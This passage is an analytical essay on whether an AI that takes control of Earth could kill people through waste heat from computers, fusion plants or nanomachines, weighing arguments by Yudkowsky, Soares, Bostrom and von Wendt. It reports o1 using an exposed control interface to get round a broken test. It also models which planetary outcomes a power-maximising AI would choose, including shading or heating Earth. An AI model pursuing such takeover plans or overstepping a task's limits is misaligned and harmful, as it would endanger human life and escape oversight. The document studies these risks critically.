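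If the hottest hours became 12 °C hotter, that coolant would have to enter at about 61 °C. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chip can take coolant at up to 60 °C before it has to slow down to stay below its 105 °C limit. Warming that made most inhabited regions lethal would therefore bring existing hardware to its limit only in the hottest places, and even there refrigeration could cool the coolant enough.

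A hotter chip wastes more energy because more current leaks through transistors that are switched off. *Heat* (2025) gives this leakage as proportional to T²e^(−b/T), where T is temperature and b is a constant. The leakage adds to static power, which a chip draws even when nothing switches. *Energy Calculus* (2026) puts the rise in static power at 0.5 to 1% per degree for current data-centre chips. Designers can reduce leakage by using transistors that are harder to switch on, but these need a higher voltage and so use more energy each time they switch.

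The table uses Gaalema and colleagues' estimates for the energy a Rubin chip needs per token (a word or piece of a word). The last two columns assume an ideal radiator at the coolant's temperature, facing empty space.

| Coolant | Clock speed | Energy per token | Heat shed per m² | Tokens per second per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 2.78 GHz | 0.170 J | 450 W | 2,600 |
| 45 °C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 580 W | 2,700 |
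| 60 °C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 700 W | 2,500 |
| 85 °C | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J | 930 W | 2,900 |

The radiator sheds twice as much heat at 85 °C as at 25 °C, but output rises by only about 10%, and the AI needs more chips because each runs at a slower clock speed. Only the 45 °C row starts from published operating conditions. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated the others, and the 25 °C row also assumes a better way of spreading heat. Still, with chips like today's, an AI would gain almost nothing from running them hotter.

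Better materials could change this. *Nonvolatile Electrochemical Memory at 600 °C Enabled by Composition Phase Separation* (Li, Jalbert and colleagues, 2024) gives 150 °C as the usual limit for silicon and demonstrates a memory device that stores data at 600 °C. The review *Materials for High Temperature Digital Electronics* (2024) cites silicon carbide circuits that ran for a year at 500 °C and others that worked above 800 °C. These circuits are far simpler than an AI chip, but they suggest that the 105 °C limit applies to today's designs rather than to computing in general.

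The AI could also use heat pumps to keep its chips cool and its radiators hot. Moving one joule from chips at temperature T_c to a radiator at T_h takes at least T_h/T_c − 1 joules of work, which also becomes heat, so the radiator has to shed at least T_h/T_c joules. At the Landauer limit, a colder chip uses less energy to erase a bit, but an ideal pump uses exactly the energy saved, so each erasure sends kT_h ln 2 to the radiator however cold the chip is. If a chip's energy use doesn't depend on its temperature, the heat the chips can give off is the radiator's output, which is proportional to T_h⁴, divided by T_h/T_c. For a fixed T_c, that is proportional to T_h³, so the T³ law holds for ordinary chips too, as long as the AI has energy to spare for the pumps. With coolant at 60 °C and radiators at 100 °C, an ideal pump needs 0.12 joules per joule moved, and a real one perhaps twice that.

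### Storing heat in the ocean

The AI could exceed Earth's limit for a while by putting heat into the sea. The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water, and warming all of it by one degree takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules. If none of the heat escaped to space, the oceans would warm at these rates:

| Power | Whole ocean | Top 100 metres only |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ W (10,000 TW) | 0.06 °C a year | 2 °C a year |
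| 10¹⁷ W (100,000 TW) | 0.6 °C a year | 21 °C a year |

The difference between the columns matters because the ocean takes about a thousand years to mix on its own, so the AI would have to pump water between the surface and the depths. If it did this well, it could run at 10¹⁷ W for about 20 years before the whole ocean warmed by 12 °C, even though that power is several times what would eventually cause a runaway greenhouse effect.

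This would only delay the problem for an AI that planned to compute on Earth for thousands of years. But the planet's long-term limit might not matter to an AI that wanted a few decades of intense computing before moving elsewhere. People would then be left with a warmer ocean, which would keep heating the air after the machines had stopped.

### Small, very hot radiators

A surface at 600 K emits about 7,300 W/m², nineteen times as much as one at 288 K. Shedding 10¹⁶ W would take 1.4 million square kilometres of radiators at 600 K, or 0.3% of Earth's surface. If the heat went straight to space, the AI could run an enormous number of computers while barely warming the planet.

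Clear air would absorb most of the radiation from a surface at 600 K. This radiation is strongest near a wavelength of 5 micrometres, close to bands that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb strongly. Clear air lets infrared through mainly at about 3.4 to 4.1 and 8 to 13 micrometres. Roughly a third of the radiation falls in these two gaps and a few smaller ones, and the air absorbs most of the rest. Clouds would block the gaps as well.

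Heat pumps add to the heat that the radiators must release. Raising heat from 333 K to 600 K takes at least 0.8 joules of work per joule of heat moved, so one joule from the chips becomes at least 1.8 joules at the radiator. If the air absorbs two-thirds of that, it receives at least 1.2 joules, compared with one joule if the AI had released the chips' heat directly into the air.

Coatings that emit only in the gaps would work much better. At 600 K, a coating limited to the two main gaps could emit about 2,300 W/m², most of which would escape through dry, clear air. The AI would need radiators on just under 1% of Earth's surface to shed 10¹⁶ W. This looks like the best way to shed a lot of heat from the ground without warming the planet much, though nobody has built such radiators on that scale. The best sites would be high, cold and dry, above all Antarctica, which is also a likely refuge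 for people.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing them through what engineers call reversible computing. In the 1970s the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a machine could keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state.

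Earley (2022) proves in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must give off heat, because noise keeps causing errors that the machine has to correct. The heat per operation is proportional to the speed. A machine running at half speed does half as many operations, each with half the heat, so it gives off a quarter as much heat in total. Four such machines give off as much heat as one at full speed and do twice as much computing. In general, the total rate of computing is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of machines and the rate at which heat is removed.

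A maximiser would therefore build a huge number of slow computers. It would still have reason to use all the cooling capacity it could get, because doubling the heat it can shed would increase its computing by 41% with the same machines. But it would have much less reason to run hot, because in Earley's formula the entropy from errors also rises with the square of the temperature. If the chips are as hot as the radiator, combining this with the T³ law makes the maximum rate proportional to only the square root of T. Going from 288 K to 373 K would then raise the rate by 14% instead of more than doubling it.

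The slow machines would also need far more material. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing reversible circuits, lists the extra wires, unwanted outputs and additional steps these circuits require. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), converting an ordinary chip would probably increase its area. The AI might run out of material or factories before it ran out of cooling, and it would then no longer be heat-limited.

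### Shading Earth

Of everything the AI could do to release more waste heat without changing Earth's temperature, blocking sunlight would help the most. Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight. If the AI blocked all of it and released the same amount of waste heat, spread evenly, the average temperature would stay near 15 °C. The AI could then use over 6,000 times as much energy as humanity does today. Nachtrieb and Smith treat sunlight as fixed when they calculate how much energy use would heat the surface to 100 °C. Without sunlight, the simple formula allows about 55% more energy use at that temperature.

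| Planet | Room for waste heat |
|---|---|
| Sunlit, at today's temperature | almost none |
| Sunlit, just short of a runaway greenhouse | perhaps 20–60 W/m² |
| Shaded, at today's temperature | about 240 W/m² |
| Shaded, just short of a runaway greenhouse | about 280–310 W/m² |

Shading the planet would therefore help the AI roughly four to twelve times as much as heating it. Once the planet is dark, heating it would add little. Warming it from 288 K to about 325 K, where one climate model reaches its limit of 295 W/m², would allow 24% more waste heat, but each erasure would take 13% more energy. The net gain in computation would be about 10%, and the warming would risk a runaway greenhouse effect that would destroy the machines.

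The planet would have mild temperatures but no daylight or seasons, and no plant could grow outdoors. Crops would fail well before the shade was complete. Partial shade would hurt people less, but an AI that cared only about computing would have no reason to stop there, since each 1% of absorbed sunlight it blocked would allow it to release another 1,200 TW of waste heat.

Goldblatt and Watson consider shading Earth as a way for our remote descendants to stop a runaway greenhouse caused by the brightening Sun. They reject reflective particles in the stratosphere as too short-lived and worry that sunshades in space might need too much maintenance. Both objections would be weaker for an AI with automated factories. A single shade could sit 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the combined gravity of Earth and the Sun lets an object keep pace with Earth. To block all direct sunlight from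 there, it would have to be about 26,000 kilometres across, twice Earth's diameter. An AI able to build it could probably put computers in space instead.

Mirrors on the ground would be easier, though they could not reflect the roughly one-third of sunlight that air and clouds absorb first. The AI could also dry out the air by covering the oceans. With no greenhouse gases, the ground at 288 K would lose 390 W/m² to space instead of 238.

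### The case for waiting in the cold

This assumes that the AI wants to compute soon. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation maximising its total computation should wait. They propose this "aestivation hypothesis", named after the sleep in which some animals pass a hot summer, as a reason why we see no aliens. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the radiation that fills the universe is cooling from its present 3 K towards about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which it will reach in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

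An AI that reasoned this way would regard filling Earth with hot computers as a great waste of fuel. It might still do so briefly. Sandberg and colleagues expect such a civilisation to expand first, to secure raw materials, and only then go dormant. They also assume that it hardly discounts the future, which they defend by arguing that an advanced mind could pause itself and experience the wait as an instant. An AI that cared more about the next century than about the next trillion years would not have this reason to wait.

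Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamic argument for waiting. They argue that computing uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, and that one bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit at any temperature. The entropy need not go into the radiation of deep space, because today's universe is full of systems that can absorb it, such as pairs of bodies at different temperatures. A heat engine running between two such bodies can power erasures until their temperatures are equal. Waiting therefore gains a civilisation nothing until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the negentropy in it.

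Their argument seems right, and it removes the reason to leave Earth alone for now, but it does not make a hot Earth efficient. Bennett and colleagues warn that a civilisation "eats the seed corn" if it pushes entropy irreversibly into the background radiation while that is still warm. They also call it wasteful to let heat flow freely from warm machines to cold surroundings. A planet radiating at 300 K or more does both. A patient AI would avoid this with most of its resources, but it might burn Earth's fuel for a faster start because that fuel is such a small part of what it could eventually reach.

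In a forum post that the site's moderators judged not quite good enough for publication, SC2_Alexandros (2025) claims that an AI planning over billions of years would remove gas from the Sun to dim it and make it last longer, which would freeze Earth's biosphere. SC2_Alexandros presents this as nearly inevitable for any AI that wants to survive for long. That is far too strong, because such an AI could collect the sunlight instead or get its energy from other stars. Earth could still freeze if an AI took away the sunlight and didn't replace it with waste heat. With no sunlight and 1,000 TW of heat from machines, Earth's surface would cool to around 80 K. Computers at the Landauer limit would get between three and four times as many erasures from each joule at that temperature as they do at 288 K.

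### Which outcome the AI would choose

The best temperature for the AI depends on its energy supply, how long it plans to stay and whether it can build a shade.

| Outcome for Earth | When it would be the AI's best choice |
|---|---|
| Hot, short of a runaway | It has plentiful energy from fuel, wants to stay on Earth and cannot block much sunlight. |
| Hot, with a runaway to follow | It wants a few decades of intense computing and does not care what happens to Earth afterwards. |
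| Dark but mild | It has plentiful energy from fuel, wants to stay and can block sunlight. |
| Dark and cold | It is short of energy, so it collects the sunlight elsewhere or slows the Sun's burning. |
| Nearly unchanged | It runs short of chips or energy before cooling, or computes elsewhere without blocking Earth's sunlight. |

An AI that could do all of these things would have little reason to keep Earth hot permanently, since shading the planet would let it release several times more waste heat without endangering its hardware. A temporarily hot Earth is more likely, during a period when the AI can build power plants and computers very quickly but cannot yet build large structures in space. That period might last only years or decades, but that could be long enough to kill most people.

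## Fusion-powered factories and the boiling of the oceans

The best-known version of the scenario is set in such a period of rapid building on Earth. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that runs its power stations and factories as hot as the machines can tolerate. The heat kills people without the AI having to attack them. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a critical review of the book published by Mindplex, summarises the claim as saying that waste heat or industrial byproducts alone would be enough to make Earth uninhabitable.

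Yudkowsky was blunter on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025). According to Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots*, he pointed to Earth's limited ability to radiate heat and said that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". He described this as one of several ways an AI might kill people, another being to kill them on purpose to stop them from building a rival.

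### The argument in steps

Neither author sets the heat argument out formally. It seems to need six premises:

1. An AI gains the power to reshape the planet and does not care whether people live.
2. More energy and more computers would help it get more of whatever it wants.
3. It builds factories that build further factories, so its energy use multiplies until something stops it.
4. Fusion gives it so much fuel that it reaches a limit on heat before it runs short of energy.
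5. Its machines can stand more heat than people can.
6. It keeps adding heat until the machines reach their limit.

Soares defends the first two in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He argues that training gives AI systems drives that nobody asked for, and that more sunlight or computers would usually help satisfy them. He compares people to ants that die under a skyscraper. He says the argument doesn't depend on an AI rapidly improving itself, although he thinks that could happen.

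The idea of self-expanding factories comes up in the *Transcript* of Yudkowsky's Bankless Q&A. He expects an AI to want its own physical infrastructure because working through human hands would be "glacially slow". To explain how it might build this, he refers listeners to *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's 1992 book on machines that assemble products from individual molecules.

Machines can clearly tolerate more heat than people, since some servers already run on coolant at 45 °C. It is harder to judge whether the AI would have enough fuel, how fast it could build, and whether it would refuse to stop.

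### Fuel from the sea

About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 in seawater is deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that can serve as fusion fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate the total energy in it. They multiply 33 grams per cubic metre by 1.386 billion cubic kilometres of water, which gives 2.27 × 10¹⁹ moles of deuterium. If a reactor also burns the tritium and helium-3 that form along the way, six deuterium nuclei release 43.2 million electronvolts, or 694 billion joules per mole of deuterium. The total is then 1.58 × 10³¹ joules, more than twenty million times the energy in all coal, oil, natural gas and mined uranium together. Leaving the helium-3 unburnt would reduce this total by about 31%.

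Fusing the deuterium in a litre of seawater would release about 11 billion joules, as much as burning more than 300 litres of petrol. The oceans could supply 8,000 TW for about 60 million years. That much power would probably be enough to warm Earth by 12 °C and make most inhabited regions lethal in the hot season.

The first fusion power stations would probably burn deuterium with tritium, because that combination fuses more easily than deuterium alone. Tritium is rare in nature, so the AI would have to make it from lithium. Lithium-6 is the isotope best suited to this, and the lithium-6 in seawater could yield about 6 × 10²⁷ joules. That would supply 8,000 TW for more than 20,000 years, so the AI would have enough fuel even if it never mastered pure deuterium fusion.

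### How long the oceans would take to boil

Heating the oceans from their average temperature of about 4 °C to 100 °C takes 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning the water into steam at that temperature takes another 3.2 × 10²⁷, for a total of 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. The steam's pressure would raise the boiling point, but this hardly changes the total because hotter water needs less additional heat to vaporise.

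The deuterium in the sea holds over 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans. A lack of fuel would therefore not stop an AI from boiling them, but doing so would take a long time unless its power output were absurdly high.

Only heat that Earth cannot radiate away would help boil the oceans. With 20 W/m² or less of waste heat, Earth would probably settle at a higher temperature and keep its oceans. Above the limit for a runaway greenhouse, nearly all the excess heat would go into warming and evaporating water. An AI that exceeded that limit by 10 W/m² would take about 23,000 years to evaporate the oceans.

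The table shows what larger surpluses would do. The middle column assumes that the heat stays in the top 100 metres of the sea, so it gives the shortest plausible time.

| Surplus heat | Top 100 metres of ocean 12 °C warmer after | Oceans gone after |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ W | 6 years | 12,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ W | 7 months | 1,200 years |
| 10¹⁸ W | 3 weeks | 120 years |
| 10¹⁹ W | 2 days | 12 years |

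To produce a surplus of 10¹⁷ W (100,000 TW), the machines would have to release perhaps 110,000 to 130,000 TW, roughly 6,000 to 7,000 times humanity's present energy use. Boiling the oceans in ten years would take a surplus of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ W. That is 23,000 watts for every square metre of the globe, nearly seventy times the average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere.

People would die early in this process, more than a thousand years before the last of the ocean evaporated. The atmosphere stores much less heat than the sea, and 10¹⁷ W would warm it by almost 2 °C a day if none of the heat escaped to the sea or space. The sea would absorb much of the heat, but a lethal summer could still come within a year or two on land far from the coast. Harvests would fail at about the same time, so people in cooled buildings would need stored food or crops grown under lamps.

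### Machines in a boiling world

An AI that ran its machines as hot as they could tolerate would not necessarily boil the oceans. When the surface reached 100 °C, less than half a percent of the water would have evaporated. The rest would evaporate only as the temperature and pressure rose further, towards 374 °C and about 270 times today's atmospheric pressure. Long before that, the AI's chips would need refrigeration or more heat-resistant materials.

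Some factory equipment could withstand the heat, since furnaces and steam turbines already work above 500 °C. But power stations can turn less of their heat into electricity when their surroundings are hotter. With steam at 800 K, the theoretical limit on efficiency falls from 62.5% in surroundings at 300 K to 53% at 373 K and 19% at 647 K (374 °C). At 647 K, the AI would get less than a third as much electricity from the same amount of heat as at 300 K.

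This gives an AI that planned to stay on Earth another reason to stop before the oceans boiled. Yudkowsky's remark about people getting cooked is therefore more plausible than the phrase about boiling the oceans. An AI might still boil them if it no longer needed Earth, or if it built so fast that it overshot.

### If fusion never works

The table shows how long each of the other fuels could supply 10¹⁶ W (10,000 TW) if the AI had to rely on it. This figure counts all the heat, not just the electricity. The energies for fossil fuels, deuterium and mined uranium in present reactors come from Nachtrieb and Smith.

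| Fuel | Energy in joules | Duration at 10¹⁶ W |
|---|---|---|
| Mined uranium, present reactors | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 6 days |
| Natural gas | 2.7 × 10²² | 1 month |
| Oil | 3.3 × 10²² | 5 weeks |
| Coal | 5.8 × 10²³ | 22 months |
| Mined uranium, breeder reactors | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 years |
| Uranium from seawater, present reactors | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 years |
| Uranium from seawater, breeder reactors | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 years |
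| Uranium and thorium in the top 10 metres of land, breeder reactors | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 14,000 years |
| Deuterium from seawater | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 50 million years |

Fossil fuels would last two years. In that time, their waste heat would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 4 °C. This warming would then begin to fade, but the carbon dioxide would keep warming the planet for centuries.

Today's reactors split less than 1% of the uranium mined for them. Breeder reactors turn the rest into plutonium and split that too, which yields about 80 trillion joules per kilogram of mined uranium, or 150 times as much. Russia already runs two large breeders. Even at that yield, breeders would use up the known and expected uranium deposits within three years.

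Seawater holds far more uranium, about 4.5 billion tonnes, but at only 3.3 micrograms per litre. To fuel breeder reactors producing 10¹⁶ W, the AI would have to extract all the uranium from 38 million cubic metres of water a second, which is more than the Gulf Stream carries past Florida. Getting enough deuterium for the same power would require less than half the flow of the Rhine.

Uranium from the sea could keep Earth lethally hot for centuries, but it holds only a tenth of the energy needed to boil the oceans. Ordinary rock also contains fuel, at roughly 3 grams of uranium and 10 grams of thorium per tonne. A breeder reactor could get about a trillion joules from those 13 grams, far more than it takes to dig up and crush the rock. The top 9 metres of the world's land would hold enough fuel to boil the oceans. To generate 10¹⁶ W, the AI would have to process about 300 billion tonnes of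 rock a year, around three times the mass of all the materials the world economy now extracts.

The greater difficulty with breeders is starting them. A large one needs several tonnes of plutonium or enriched uranium before it can run, and typical designs take ten years or more to breed enough for a second reactor. All mineable uranium contains about 77,000 tonnes of fissile material, which might start 15,000 reactors with a combined heat output of around 40 TW. Reaching 10,000 TW from there would take eight doublings, or at least eighty years. An AI could shorten this with better designs or uranium from seawater, but fission seems likely to overheat a planet much more slowly than fusion would.

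So the scenario does not strictly need fusion. It needs fusion, or some comparable source, if it is to happen quickly. (Solar power is the other large source, and it heats the planet in a different way.)

### Building the power stations

Nobody has built a working fusion power station. The company Helion has promised a commercially competitive plant by 2028, which the physicist Adam Becker calls "delusional" in an interview with Takver (2026), *Tech Billionaires' AI Space Empire Fantasies*. Becker thinks forty years is more realistic, and probably optimistic.

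Nachtrieb and Smith note that scientists have demonstrated scientific breakeven, at which the fuel releases more energy than goes into it. In December 2022, lasers at a US national laboratory delivered about 2 million joules to a pellet of deuterium and tritium, which released about 3 million. The lasers drew roughly 300 million joules from the grid, so a power station was still a long way off.

Becker's forecast is about human engineers working for human investors. An AI able to take control of the planet would presumably be better at designing reactors, and fusion is clearly possible in principle. The AI would still have to build prototypes, test materials under years of neutron bombardment and learn from failures. Becker's doubts are therefore a good reason to expect a delay between a takeover and working fusion power, though only weak evidence that fusion would never be achieved.

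Construction would also take time. A nuclear power station with an electrical output of one gigawatt releases about three gigawatts of heat and contains roughly half a million tonnes of concrete and steel. If fusion plants were equally heavy, releasing 10¹⁶ W of heat would require more than three million of them, which together would weigh as much as all the materials the world now extracts in about 17 years. Releasing 10¹⁷ W would require about 170 years of extraction at the same rate.

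That would be prohibitive for an economy of today's size. The argument assumes that the economy would grow, because factories would build more factories. Going from 19 TW to 8,000 TW takes almost nine doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ W takes fewer than four more. If the AI's industry doubled every year, it could reach 8,000 TW and make most inhabited regions lethal within about a decade, then reach 10¹⁷ W less than four years later. If it doubled every ten years, reaching 8,000 TW would take almost 90 years.

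No existing industry comes close to doubling every year across the whole chain from mine to finished machine. Some bacteria double in twenty minutes, which shows that matter can copy itself quickly, but they don't have to build anything like a fusion reactor. How fast an AI's factories could multiply is probably the largest uncertainty in the scenario, since it also determines how soon the AI could move its industry into space.

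### Self-replicating nanomachines

The fastest builders in this literature are nanomachines, hypothetical robots about the size of a bacterium or smaller that could make copies of themselves. Mindplex describes a science-fiction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which an escaped AI releases nanomachines that turn Earth's living matter into computing material and kill everything.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas analysed how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere and concluded that waste heat would limit them. On his assumptions, rearranging the molecules in living matter would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would run hotter,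 so the authorities would notice them sooner.

A rainforest, for example, might hold 30 kilograms of dry matter per square metre. If the machines doubled in number every 1,000 seconds, the last doubling would turn half of that matter into more machines and release 1.5 million watts per square metre. A surface would have to be at about 2,300 K to radiate that much heat, and the forest and the machines would burn long before reaching that temperature.

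Freitas's global figure is harder to reproduce. All living things have a combined dry mass of about 10¹⁵ kg, so converting them would release 10²³ joules. Over 20 months this averages 1,900 TW, or 3.7 W/m². If sustained, that heating would eventually warm Earth by about 3 °C, a little less than his 4 °C. But the ocean warms too slowly to reach that temperature in 20 months, and its top 100 metres would warm by only about 0.7 °C. Satellites could still detect the change, because 3.7 W/m² is more than the combined effect of all human influences on the climate today.

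Freitas wrote for governments that might want to stop the machines, and he thought vigilant governments could detect every case he examined in time to respond. Heat would therefore be an obstacle for an AI that was still hiding, but an AI that controlled the planet would have no reason to avoid detection. If nanomachines consumed the biosphere, the warming would hardly matter, because people would die when their food, and perhaps their bodies, were used as raw material.

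Nanomachines could overheat the planet by running at high power, even if they consumed no material around them. According to one estimate circulating online, 16 kilograms of active nanomachines per person, for ten billion people, would melt the polar ice caps. At the assumed power density of 10,000 watts per kilogram, they would release 1.6 × 10¹⁵ W in total. Spread over the globe, that is 3.1 W/m², almost exactly the present human influence on the climate, and it would eventually cause a little over 2 °C of warming.

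Melting all the ice on Greenland and Antarctica takes about 10²⁵ joules. Even if all the nanomachines' heat went into the ice, melting it would take around two centuries. In practice, most of the heat would escape to space. Greenland might lose its ice over many centuries or millennia, but most of Antarctica's would probably survive. The estimate is right that a small mass of such machines could badly disturb the climate, but it overstates how much of the ice caps would melt.

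At the same power density, 8,000 TW would take 800 million tonnes of nanomachines, less than half the world's annual steel production. If such machines are possible, the AI would need far less material than it would at half a million tonnes per power station. The machines would still need energy, and burning every living thing on Earth would supply 8,000 TW for less than a month. Even an AI with perfect nanotechnology would therefore depend on fusion, fission or sunlight to keep the planet hot.

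### Whether the AI would stop sooner

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky explains why he does not expect an AI to satisfy its goals with a modest amount of power and leave the climate alone. He mainly discusses sunlight, but the reasoning applies equally to heat.

He begins with commercial incentives. A company that built an AI that wanted only one small solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. AI developers want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks that training a system on hard problems also trains it not to give up.

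His example is OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Testers asked it to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open, and started a new copy of the software with a command to print the text. Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without any passion for chess. A version that let its opponent keep a pawn or two when a win was certain would be more complicated to build.

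He also argues that an AI content with "good enough" could reach its goal by building a second AI that maximises, so contentment might not last. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different drives, he argues, a single one that always benefits from a little more energy is enough to make the AI seek all the energy it can get.

The o1 example is weaker evidence than his argument needs. o1 found an unexpected way to do a task that someone had set, and the task ended once it had the text. Persisting at a task with an end point is quite different from wanting unlimited energy for one's own purposes. The Stockfish example has the same limitation, since Stockfish never tries to obtain a larger computer. The point about a hundred drives is stronger, because it allows most of the AI's goals to be modest. But it still requires that at least one goal is open-ended and that nothing else in the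 AI, such as a slight concern for people, outweighs a small gain in energy.

If he is right and the AI always wants more, it would still have reason on a sunlit Earth to stop just short of a runaway greenhouse, at 10,000 to 31,000 TW. That limit is far too high to protect people. To keep warming to about 3 °C, the AI would have to stay below roughly 2,000 TW, giving up 80 to 94% of the heat it could otherwise release on Earth. It would probably do so only if it cared about people at least a little or could soon do its computing somewhere else.

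## Earth's surface covered with solar panels and computers

An AI without fusion could still cover the planet with solar panels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described something like this in *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that an AI that was sure people couldn't stop it might not bother to attack them. They might instead die from "habitat destruction" as it covered all of Earth's surface, "perhaps within days or weeks", with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres with cooling towers, and rocket launchers.

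*Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Bostrom's book, describes covering Earth's surface with solar panels and computers as making the planet uninhabitable. Bostrom doesn't mention temperature, but people would have nowhere to live or grow food whatever the temperature was. The heat might also kill them, depending mainly on how much of the AI's power came from reactors, which add far more heat than solar panels.

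### From almost any goal to a giant computer

Karl von Wendt argues in *Prediction* that computers would take up most of the space. His example is a "squiggle maximizer", an AI whose goal is for the universe to contain as many copies as possible of some worthless object.

Von Wendt argues that turning Earth into squiggles straight away would be a poor plan for the AI, because nearly all the matter within reach lies elsewhere. Getting to that matter takes better technology, and another AI, on Earth or in space, might interfere. The AI should therefore first make itself more intelligent, which requires more computing power. It could never be completely certain that no more intelligent rival existed, so it would keep adding computers until further delay would lose it more squiggles than the extra intelligence would gain. That might take millions or even billions of years. Von Wendt thinks the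 same holds for any goal without a deadline. Life on Earth would end because the AI deliberately removed it, the computers left no room for it, or their heat killed it.

An AI may have reason to do more even when its goal seems easy to satisfy. Von Wendt argued that an AI with a simple goal, such as existing for as long as possible, would still have a reason to become more intelligent because it might face a rival. He was replying to a commenter who suspected that such an AI would soon have researched everything that mattered to it. Bostrom makes a similar argument, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of one of his chapters. An AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and which has apparently made them, still does better by checking that there are ten than by stopping.

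Both answers assume that the AI values every increase in certainty, however small, and that pursuing it harms nothing else the AI cares about. An AI that was satisfied with 99.9% certainty would not need a planet of computers to count paperclips. The argument about a rival is stronger, because a rival could destroy everything the AI had made, and it is not obvious when an AI would have prepared enough for an opponent of unknown strength.

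Another commenter pointed out that the AI might be impatient. Von Wendt answered that even an AI that steeply discounted the future would wait, because the universe is so much bigger than Earth. This is true for delays of decades, but not for the time needed to cross cosmic distances. If each year of delay made a squiggle worth 5% less to the AI, it would wait up to about 120 years to use all the planets of the solar system, which together have roughly 450 times Earth's mass. But a reward 100,000 years away, about the time light takes to cross the galaxy, would be worth almost nothing to it, even if the reward included every atom in the observable universe. Impatience would not make Earth safer, because an impatient AI has more reason to run its machines hot, and squiggle factories also give off heat.

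The usefulness of intelligence may also have limits. A commenter noted that no AI, however clever, could beat a chess master after giving up a large enough advantage, such as a rook. Von Wendt replied that more computing always improves performance at some tasks, such as calculating digits of π or predicting the future. But the improvement can be tiny. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies how AI could transform the economy, guesses that an economy a trillion times larger might extend local weather forecasts by a week or so (*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Wiblin and Harris, 2024). A trillionfold increase is about 40 doublings, so each doubling would add about four hours.

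*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that much greater intelligence necessarily brings correspondingly greater power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's.

If returns fall this quickly, a maximiser would eventually gain more from spending its energy on factories and spacecraft than on more thinking. The commenter who raised the chess example expected Earth to become a giant factory and said this would be no better for us, which seems right as far as heat is concerned.

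A huge computer might also endanger the AI that built it, since it would have more parts that could malfunction and revolt. Von Wendt suggested double-checking everything and adding spare capacity, which would take even more computers. These measures would help against random faults but not against a flaw that all the copies shared. An AI that feared revolt would have a reason to stay on Earth, where it could supervise its computers much more closely. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the globe but hours to cross the solar system.

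Computers that covered only Earth's surface and ran on sunlight would be easier to cool than a solid sphere of computers, because each square metre would have to give off only about as much heat as it does now.

Von Wendt overstates the case in claiming that Earth's surface would be covered with solar panels and computers whatever the AI's goal. An AI with an open-ended goal would have reason to use most of Earth's available energy, but computing might not be the best use for all of it.

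### How hot a covered Earth would get

Suppose that perfectly black panels caught all the sunlight that arrives at Earth. The planet would absorb 340 W/m² instead of 238, because it would no longer reflect the other 102. Balbi and Lingam use this case to find the most power that panels on the surface could collect. If the greenhouse effect kept its present strength, the surface temperature would be

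T = 288 K × (1/0.7)^(1/4) ≈ 315 K

That is about 27 °C of warming. The true outcome would be much worse, because absorbing 340 W/m² would start a runaway greenhouse.

But panels on the ground could not catch most of the sunlight that Earth now reflects, because clouds and air reflect it before it reaches the ground. Donohoe and Battisti (2010), in *Atmospheric and surface contributions to planetary albedo*, combined data on sunlight at the surface and at the top of the atmosphere with a simple model. They found that the atmosphere accounts for 88% of Earth's albedo. The surface accounts for the other 12%, or about 12 W/m², which is the most heat that perfectly black ground could add under today's clouds.

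Real panels would add less, because they reflect perhaps 5% of the light that hits them. *The dependence of the ice-albedo feedback on atmospheric properties* (2013) gives an average albedo of 0.13 for Earth's surface and 0.05 for the oceans. Panels at sea would therefore absorb about as much light as the water they covered. Panels covering Earth's whole surface would absorb roughly three-fifths of the light the surface now reflects to space.

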